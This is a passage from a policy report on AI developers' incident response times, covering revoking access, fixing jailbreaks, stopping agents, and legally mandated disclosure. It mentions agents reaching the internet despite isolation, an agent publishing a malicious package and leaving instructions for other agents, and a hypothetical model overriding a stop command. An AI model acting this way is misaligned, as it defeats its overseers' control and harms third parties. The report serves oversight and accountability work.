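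Time to revoke is harder to state. It is normally measured from when the developer recognises a problem, but Anthropic never accepted that this one justified a withdrawal. Anthropic ended access a little over four and a half hours after the directive, or nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. These figures show how quickly the company can switch off a model under a legal order, but not that it would do so voluntarily, as the safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires.

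The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That is a strong result for a single attempt, although someone who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique, which rapid-response defences tend to block less reliably. But Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in a later test, published on 29 July, which suggests that the safeguards as a whole are robust.

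The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The system sends each blocked request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so most people still get an answer, though from a weaker model. However, Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the fix kept very little from attackers and made Fable 5 slightly worse for everyone else. The fix was worth making if restoring the model required it, but making it sooner would have prevented hardly any harm. Grading a jailbreak's severity before measuring the response time would help avoid rewarding companies for such fixes.

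### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

No agreed way of grading a jailbreak existed when the dispute began. Anthropic published a draft of one within days of Fable 5's return, after working on it with Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four scores:

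| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other models can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
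| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher has kept it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which the grader can raise but not lower. The grader might raise it if a single output is very dangerous, if the jailbreak can be combined with other unrepaired ones, or if there is no quick way to mitigate the problem. If capability gain is zero, the grading stops there and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Based on Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would probably have been graded CJS-0.

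The scale's measure of capability gain depends on what other tools can do on the day of grading. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If a developer grades slowly, the severity of a report could therefore fall while it waits in the queue. Comparing the jailbreak with the tools available on the date of the report would prevent this.

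The rule about mitigation has the opposite effect. A jailbreak with no quick remedy can move up a level, so the higher levels will contain more slow fixes. A company's critical jailbreaks might then take longer to fix than its medium ones partly because slow cases were moved up to critical. Publishing both the provisional and the final level would let readers distinguish those cases from the ones rated critical at the start.

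Anthropic promises an immediate response only for the most severe class, for which it says it "will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise applies only after Anthropic has received the report, reproduced the jailbreak and graded its severity, which took eight of the 23 days in the invented case. It covers the start of a first mitigation and sets no date for the full fix. The lower levels have no deadline. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten these early steps. A customer negotiating a contract could reasonably ask for a time limit for each level, counted from the report.

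A developer that grades jailbreak reports itself has a reason to grade them low, because a low grade saves it work. CNAS would have two US agencies do the grading, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them against models from across the industry and judge how severe the risk is. This would have been useful in June, when the government and Anthropic were arguing about the same report without a shared test. Official grading would also add a stage before the fix, so the developer shouldn't wait for the grade before putting up a temporary block.

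In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard score for the severity of software flaws.

### Closing an account

A developer can cut off an account, a running agent or internal model, or a public model or feature. Accounts are the easiest to cut off, but the speed is hardest for outsiders to judge because companies rarely publish the dates. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos "quickly" after a government request some weeks before the Fable 5 dispute. Without the dates of the request and the cut-off, readers can't tell whether that meant an hour or a week.

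Closing an account doesn't stop the person behind it from opening another. OpenAI has described one banned influence operation that came back, and others presumably return without anyone connecting the accounts. Suppose a company closes each of a scammer's accounts two days after the first harmful request, and the scammer opens a new one a day later. Over 30 days, the company closes ten accounts in a median time of two days, but the scammer has access for 20 days. A company that counts accounts rather than people would record ten fast closures, even though it failed to remove the one user behind them.

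Companies should link accounts that appear to belong to the same user and publish how many banned users returned, how soon, and how many days of access they had in total. The count will be too low, since a careful user can change payment details, devices and writing style. A company that looks harder for returning users will also find more of them, so companies should publish how they searched alongside the count.

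Bans will also hit many innocent users, because dangerous misuse is rare and even an accurate detector makes some mistakes. If 1,000 of a service's million users are misusing it, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 900 misusers and about 5,000 innocent users. Automatically banning everyone it flags would give an excellent time to revoke, but about 85% of the people banned would be innocent.

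Human review prevents most mistaken bans but takes time. A company can get much of the benefit of both speed and review by restricting a suspicious account immediately, for instance by blocking only cybersecurity requests, and closing it if a review confirms misuse. It should report the time to restriction and the time to closure separately. The number of bans it reverses on appeal, and how long those users waited, would show how much acting quickly harmed legitimate users.

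### Stopping an agent or an internal model

An agent can do damage much faster than a person typing into a chat window, so seconds may matter for agents. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published safety measures for models still in development, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. For research workloads, another mechanism stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

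This target has a clear start and stop, and an outside assessor could test it on a random day. But it covers only the period after someone has given the order. A 35-second shutdown would have made little difference on 19 July, when about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop OpenAI's tests. The automatic stop is the more important change because it removes the wait for a human decision, though it also interrupts research whenever the alarm is false.

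Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Halting Claude, for instance, would not have removed its malicious PyPI package from the systems that had already run it. An agent may also have copied passwords, started programs on other machines or left instructions for other agents, as OpenAI's did. A complete measure of time to revoke for an agent therefore runs until its output has stopped, its passwords and access tokens no longer work, and staff have found and shut down the programs it started, which could take days.

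The length of the shutdown also matters. After OpenAI took its compromised software store offline in early July, agents were back on the internet within days. Someone who recorded only that first interruption would credit OpenAI with a fast response to a problem that continued for another two weeks.

### Withdrawing a public model or feature

Three withdrawals have dates good enough to compare:

| Case | Start | First restriction | Full withdrawal or block |
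|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI completes the release on 25 April | New standing instructions to the model late on 27 April | Return to the older version begins on 28 April and takes about a day |
| Grok image editing, 2026 | Complaints about sexualised edits of real people are widespread by early January | Limited to paying subscribers on X on 9 January | X announces a block for all users on 14 January |
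| Fable 5, 2026 | Release on 9 June | None known | Access ends on 12 June |

The GPT-4o update had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them far too readily, even when their ideas were doubtful or harmful. OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday, 27 April, that the update was a mistake, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. Counting from then, the first mitigation took hours and the withdrawal took about two days. OpenAI could move this fast partly because the previous version was ready to restore, so nobody lost access to ChatGPT. A withdrawal is less disruptive, and a company is probably more willing to make one, when it has kept an older version that works.

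xAI's response took longer and came in a less useful order. Limiting Grok's image editing on X to paying subscribers reduced the number of people who could make sexualised edits, but those who paid could continue. The change that addressed the harm, a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, came five days later. Depending on which restriction counts as the end, the response took roughly one week or nearly two. The announcement of a block is also weaker evidence than a test that shows the block working, so the best stop date would be the day on which an outsider tried the edit and failed.

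The Fable 5 withdrawal was the fastest of the three, counted from release, and did the most damage to legitimate users. All customers lost Anthropic's most capable generally available model for 19 days. Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using to find flaws in important software, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. Anthropic could have avoided some of this harm if it had verified its users' identities, because it could then have kept the model open to the Americans whom the directive didn't cover. But verification on that scale would have reduced users' privacy and made the model less convenient to use.

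A company can also withdraw part of a model without calling it a withdrawal. Anthropic released Fable 5 with biology safeguards so broad that many legitimate biology questions went to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate biologists but accepted that because misuse in the field could be catastrophic. For working biologists, the effect was much the same as losing access to the model. A count of withdrawals should therefore include safeguards that block most of a subject. Otherwise, a company could keep a withdrawal off its record by blocking a whole field instead of switching off a feature.

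A developer cannot cut off access to a model with downloadable weights, because existing copies don't depend on the developer's servers. The developer can delete the files from its website and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, but this only prevents new downloads from those sites. The time to revoke for such a model should be entered as "cannot be revoked", because a blank could look like missing data and the date the files were deleted would suggest that access had ended.

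Downloadable models also limit what a developer gains by withdrawing a hosted one. A November 2026 review of AI in software vulnerability research, also titled *SoK*, compares Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model from Anthropic, with GLM 5.3, whose weights became available four months later. In Anthropic's tests, GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. If that four-month gap is typical, cutting off a dangerous capability on a hosted model keeps it from attackers for some months. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

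### How long software companies take

Nobody has published comparable fix times for AI developers, so it is natural to look to ordinary software for a sense of scale. *SoK* gives the following medians from report to fix:

| Programme | Period | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative | Each year from 2016 to 2026 | 96 to 119 days |
| Chrome, outside reports | 2020 to 2023 | 50 days |
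| Chrome, outside reports | 2025 | 44 days |
| Chrome, outside reports | 2026 | 36 to 45 days |
| Chrome, reports naming an AI system as the finder | 2026 | 16 to 26 days |

The number of publicly recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, but these times barely changed. Chrome's faster handling of AI-found flaws is encouraging, though the cause is uncertain. The reports of those flaws may include better evidence, or the flaws may be easier to fix.

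These standards, by which a three-week jailbreak fix looks quick, are too lenient for AI developers in one important respect. Once a software company has released a fix, its customers still have to install it. One study in the review found that patching half of the vulnerable machines took 27 days, even with silent automatic updates. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. An AI developer that installs a new classifier on its own servers protects every user of the hosted model at once, and it can put up a temporary block without its customers' cooperation. Taking forty days to fix a serious jailbreak would therefore be poor for a hosted AI model, even though it would be about average for Chrome.

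In other ways the comparison is unfair to AI developers. A software fix usually removes the flaw for good. In one study the review cites, only about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. An AI developer has to repeat the work when attackers adapt. The developer also has to avoid blocking harmless requests, which is seldom a problem when a programmer corrects a memory-handling error.

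The software medians may also reflect deadlines as much as the difficulty of the work. The Zero Day Initiative gives companies 120 days, and its yearly medians all fall just below that, so companies may be using most of the time they have. Jailbreaks have no customary deadline, so an AI developer's fix times depend more on its own priorities.

Finally, the medians leave out open cases, which can be the large majority. Google's Project Zero sends carefully selected reports, and 93% of those from 2019 to 2021 were fixed. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of other people's software, who had fixed 165 of them, or about 5%, by November 2026. Readers could learn almost nothing about a typical report from the median for those 165. The same could easily happen with jailbreaks if a developer fixes the few that attract publicity and leaves the rest in a queue. A published time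 to fix therefore needs to be accompanied by the number of reports received, the number fixed and the age of those still open.

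## Time to disclose to victims, authorities and the public

Fixing a jailbreak stops the next attack but doesn't help someone whose password has already been stolen. That person needs a warning, and the police, other developers and the public may need one too. Time to disclose needs to be measured separately for each audience, because each uses the notice differently.

### What each audience does with a notice

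Victims need notice so they can limit the damage by changing a password, cancelling a card or disconnecting an infected computer. A warning to them rarely has to describe the jailbreak, so the developer can send it before it has a fix or fully understands what happened. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that US state laws requiring notice to victims cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, and the estimate does not show whether faster notice helps more.

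Developers often don't know who the victims are. A company that finds a user running a romance scam may have the scammer's messages but no names or addresses for the people who received them. In that case, the record should show "victims unknown" and the date the company passed the case to someone who might identify them, such as a bank or the police.

Authorities can connect incidents at several companies and use powers that a developer lacks, such as seizing a server. The European Commission lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of its reporting rules. For both purposes, an incomplete report within a day or two is usually more useful than a full one after a month. The choice of recipient also matters, partly because a leaked report of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*,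 suggest sending cybersecurity and biosecurity information to specialist agencies in each field, and they put the ability to protect sensitive information first among the qualities a recipient needs.

Other developers need to be told about a fault so that they can look for it in their own models. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. Developers can also notify each other privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how exactly they use it. Kolt and colleagues propose giving this information only to developers that contribute their own. That would give companies a reason to take part, but if a company stayed out, its users would remain exposed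 to faults that its competitors already knew about.

The public includes customers, researchers and victims nobody has identified yet, and some of them will notice things the developer's systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a public notice also reaches attackers, so what it contains matters more than how soon it is published.

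Suppose a few people know a jailbreak and misuse it twice a day, and the developer needs 20 days to fix it. If the method stays secret, they misuse it 40 times. If a researcher publishes it on day 5 and misuse jumps to 40 times a day, the total is 610. Jumps like this have happened with software flaws. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) studied flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, and found that attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. That was the extreme case, and some of the attacks might have happened without disclosure.

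A developer can avoid most of this harm by announcing which model has the problem, what the problem makes possible and what users should do, while withholding the prompts. It can publish this notice early and the technical account after the fix.

### The legal deadlines

The four sets of rules that matter most for frontier developers all concern notice to authorities. None requires the developer to tell victims or other developers, although data protection law may require notice to victims when an incident exposes personal data.

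| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities or, for some systems, the EU AI Office | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
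| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours for the same risk | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
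| Clock start | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
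| Reports public? | No, but a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No, but a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No | No |

The two US states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York kept a much shorter deadline and a stricter rule for when it starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has formally decided that it has. California counts from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define the word, so a company could argue that it was still investigating.

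Both states require the developer to send the 24-hour report to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. This duty covers only critical safety incidents, so an imminent danger that doesn't meet that definition doesn't trigger it.

The states also require the same four facts in a report: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The deadline runs from the date of discovery, which isn't required, so an official who received only these facts couldn't tell whether the developer had met it. Either state could add the discovery date to its form without new legislation, since the law sets a minimum.

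All frontier developers must report, but the California Legislature set penalties only for large ones, at up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate also limits its penalties to large developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The European rules depend on the product. Article 73 covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, policing or running a power grid. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission (2025) treats the two duties as separate. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines, but it is voluntary, so a developer that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, must still report but has no fixed deadline.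 Signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and many summaries still give that date. But the article covers only systems classed as high-risk, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that decide which systems those are. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market at those dates are mostly exempt unless their makers change them significantly. The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay the reporting duties for general-purpose models.

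Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. Systems for critical infrastructure are one of the exceptions.

The European Union's *Article 73* also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. A developer that wants to retrain a model the same afternoon therefore has a good reason to report first. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later, so reporting shouldn't delay the fix for long. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notice.

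### One incident with four due dates

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. In early 2028, a newly installed AI agent controls part of a European electricity network. Its supplier developed the frontier model inside the agent and also offers that model in California and New York. On day 0, the agent keeps running after a command to stop, wrecks several transformers and injures a technician.

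The network operator sees at once that the agent did it. On day 2, the operator tells the developer, without knowing whether the model or some other software was at fault. On day 3, the developer's engineers find logs showing that the model overrode the command. On day 6, a company committee formally concludes that the developer lost control of the model.

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Report due |
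|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | The operator's awareness on day 0, or the developer's on day 2 | Day 2 or 4 |
| Code of Practice | The developer learns on day 3 that its model was involved | Day 5 |
| New York | The logs support a reasonable belief on day 3 | Day 6 |
| California | Discovery, on day 3 or arguably day 6 | Day 18 or 21 |

If the Article 73 deadline runs from when the operator learns of the incident, the report is due on the day the developer first hears of it. A developer that reported to everyone on day 6 would be on time in New York, late in Europe, and at least 12 days early in California. Readers therefore learn little about a company's speed from the claim that it "reported within the legal deadline" unless the company names the law.

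Suppose instead that the technician steps clear and the transformers survive, so the power returns within an hour. The model has failed in the same way, but nobody is hurt and nothing irreversible has happened, so probably none of the four rules requires a report. The US definitions might still cover the case if the model had deceived its developer and so materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Most jailbreak reports from researchers also fall outside the rules because no such harm has occurred. Kolt and colleagues would have developers share near misses like this one too, which makes sense because an authority could learn as much from the harmless failure as from the injury.

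Outsiders will learn little about response times from these reports. California's legislators kept them confidential because publication "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That worry is reasonable while a fault is unfixed, but much weaker a year later. With enough incidents, the yearly summaries could include the median time from discovery to report without identifying individual companies, but neither state requires this.

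### When the danger is a user

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since the previous June. An automated system had flagged conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting. It had judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

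By the measures in the previous sections, OpenAI did reasonably well. Its monitoring flagged the user, people reviewed the conversations, and the company ended access months before the attack. But closing the account did not make the user less dangerous to other people, and OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second one. Of the four response times, only the time to disclose to the police reflects what went wrong. When the attack took place, about eight months after the June review, OpenAI had still not notified them.

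None of the legal deadlines would have required a call. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and in June there was no harm to report. The European rules also apply once harm has occurred.

In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. OpenAI had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, and it promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It wrote that it would have referred the account closed in June under the new rules. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

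We can't know whether a call would have prevented the attack, since the police might have found too little to act on. Hindsight also makes it easy to judge the June decision too harshly. OpenAI's reviewers presumably see many violent conversations from people who are writing fiction, venting anger or asking for help. If 10,000 accounts a year contained such conversations and ten of the users were planning an attack, reporting them all would mean reporting 9,990 people who were not. Some of those people would face armed officers at their door, and others would stop telling anyone their thoughts.

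Notifying police quickly is therefore a poor target by itself, since a company could meet it by reporting everybody. A better target is the time from the first flag to a human decision, whichever way the decision goes. This should be hours when a conversation mentions a weapon and a real person. The company could also publish its threshold for referral, how many cases its staff reviewed and how many they referred. If referrals fell suddenly after the threshold changed, the public could then see it before the next attack.

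### Do deadlines speed up notice or thin it out?

AI reporting rules are too new to have produced evidence, but listed companies in the United States have had a comparable deadline since December 2023. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline does not run from the discovery of the incident, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay".

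Microsoft was among the first to file. It detected an intrusion by a Russian state group on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it on 19 January, the fourth business day after detection. Microsoft said in the filing that the intruders had read some employees' email, and that it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The important information came seven weeks later, when Microsoft amended the filing to add that the group had used what it stole to try to get further into the company's systems, and had reached some of its source code.

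This seems to be typical. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed filings from roughly the rule's first year and found that 78% came within eight days of discovery, while fewer than one in ten described the material impact. About 42% of the companies filed more than once about the same incident. The review doesn't show how much of this speed the rule caused, because companies that disclosed incidents before the rule did so by choice and were probably unrepresentative.

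The rule also led several early filers to use the new form for incidents that they had not judged to be material, apparently to be safe. In May 2024, an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which ones were material. British officials had seen similar over-reporting after European data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline in 2018. In September of that year, the deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that about a third of roughly 500 weekly calls concerned breaches that did not need reporting, and that some reports were incomplete.

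On this evidence, a short deadline probably leads to earlier first notices, but also to thinner reports and more trivial ones. That is worthwhile for an authority trying to stop an attack, provided that a fuller report follows. The Code of Practice requires updates and a final report, whereas the California and New York laws only provide that a developer "may" amend its first report. Anyone measuring time to disclose should therefore record two dates, one for the first notice and one for the notice that explained what had happened and what the recipient should do. In Microsoft's case, these dates were seven weeks apart.

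The SEC rule also shows why a deadline's starting point matters more than its length. A company that spends two months deciding whether an incident is material can still file "within four business days" of that decision. New York's reasonable-belief test makes such a delay harder to defend.

### The 90-day convention

The deadlines described so far bind companies that know about a problem. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, sets a deadline for fixing it, and publishes it after that deadline whether or not there is a fix.

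Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in other companies' software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known period. If the company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero now waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120.

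The main argument for a deadline is that without one, companies leave privately reported flaws unfixed. Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero's own figures also support the argument. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, although other changes in those years may have contributed.

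The main argument against a fixed disclosure deadline is that it can hurt users when a fix is nearly ready. In January 2015, Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft's Chris Betz complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer as a result. The next month, Google added a 14-day grace period for companies that had already scheduled a fix.

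Whether a deadline helps depends on how often companies meet it. Suppose that without a deadline, the developer would take 200 days to fix the jailbreak that a few people misuse twice a day, which allows 400 misuses. If the developer meets a 90-day deadline, there are 180. If it misses by ten days and publication at the deadline raises misuse to 40 a day, there are 580. With these invented numbers, the deadline reduces misuse on average if developers meet it more than 45% of the time. Software companies meet Project Zero's deadlines much more often than that, but nobody knows how often AI developers would meet theirs.

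Ninety days is probably too long to wait before disclosing a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can retrain a classifier in days and doesn't have to wait for users to install it. A fault that requires retraining the model itself would justify more time.

Publishing the method after a fix is riskier for AI than for ordinary software. Once users have installed a software fix, the published details are mostly harmless to them. A full description of a jailbreak can still help attackers after the fix, because they can alter the prompt to get past the new classifier. A researcher could set a short deadline for announcing that the jailbreak exists and whether the developer has fixed it, then publish the prompts much later or not at all.

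Project Zero has partly adopted this approach. Under a trial policy announced in July 2025, it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the company and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details at that stage. A similar notice about an AI developer would give attackers very little information, since they already assume that jailbreaks exist, and it would make public the date from which the time to fix is measured.

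## What outsiders can measure and how to do it

Outsiders can time an AI developer's response when they cause the event that starts the clock. Project Zero, for example, can publish the date of a report because its own staff sent it. Someone who emails a jailbreak to a company likewise knows when they sent the email, and can retry the jailbreak to find out when it stops working. When a stranger misuses a model, the start date is in the company's own logs.

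### Who can see each response time

| Response time | Visibility | Who has the dates | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of a report | Measurable from outside | The person who sent the report | When anyone at the company first read it |
| Time to fix a reported jailbreak | Measurable from outside | Anyone able to retest the jailbreak | Whether the developer already knew about it |
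| Time to disclose to the public | Measurable from outside if an outsider reported the problem | Everyone | When the developer recognised a problem it found itself |
| Time to revoke an account | Partly visible | The company and the banned user | When the company recognised the misuse |
| Time to disclose to victims | Partly visible | The company and the victims it told | Victims who heard nothing |
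| Time to disclose to authorities | Partly visible | The company and the authority | Individual reports, which stay confidential |
| Time to detect | Internal only | The company | Incidents that nobody noticed |

Outsiders can easily date a public disclosure, but response time is counted from when the developer recognises the problem. If the developer found the problem itself, outsiders know only the end date. Similarly, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every customer could see when access ended, but not when staff first discussed ending it.

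A banned user could publish the date of the ban, but scammers seldom do. With the company's permission, testers can instead plant test cases, so they know the start time when measuring how long the company takes to close an account or even to detect a violation.

### Gaps in the public record

Researchers' own reports are the only public evidence in which someone outside the company supplies both dates. Few exist, and they cover safeguard failures rather than real misuse. Researchers may also be more likely to publish after a bad experience, so a collection of their reports would probably make developers look slower than they are. Barton-Cooper, for example, sent a report to xAI in October 2025 and had received only an automatic reply when he and Gleave published their essay on 3 August 2026, so the acknowledgement time was at least 276 days. The time to fix is unknown because the essay doesn't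 mention a retest.

AISI probably has a better collection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes his AISI team's two years of work with most of the frontier developers, finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. If AISI has kept the dates of its reports and the fixes, it could publish a median time to fix without revealing any prompts.

Company postmortems can contain internal dates that nobody else has. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion is unusually detailed. But the company chooses which incidents to write up and which dates to include, and a reader can't tell whether it left out an earlier warning.

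Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database can include cases that a company would rather not publicize. But they rely heavily on press coverage, which seldom gives the date of an internal alert or a repair, so they are more useful for checking whether a company's own list of incidents is complete than for measuring how quickly it responded.

Regulators' files may eventually be the best source on the most serious incidents, because developers must report them. For now, the reports are confidential, and neither California nor New York requires them to include the date of discovery.

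### Assessors inside the companies

Someone with access to a company's alerts, incident tickets and messages could measure detection properly. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including how it responds to a model's worrying behaviour.

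Both leading developers gave outside evaluators some inside access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

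| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
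| Redactions | Anthropic decides what falls into predefined sensitive categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other publication terms | Anthropic has no veto | Findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
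| Can tell readers how redactions affected the findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These terms would matter a lot for measuring response times. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a colleague noticed a problem three weeks before the official detection date. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI attested to it or Apollo found independent evidence, such as a dated message. It could report that OpenAI had declined to attest, which would at least warn readers. A ban on results about internal-only models would be more serious, since an unreleased research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's full findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

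Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Slack may be the most important omission for measuring detection, because employees often mention a problem to each other before anyone opens a ticket. In the Hugging Face case, some staff knew about the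 agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response did.

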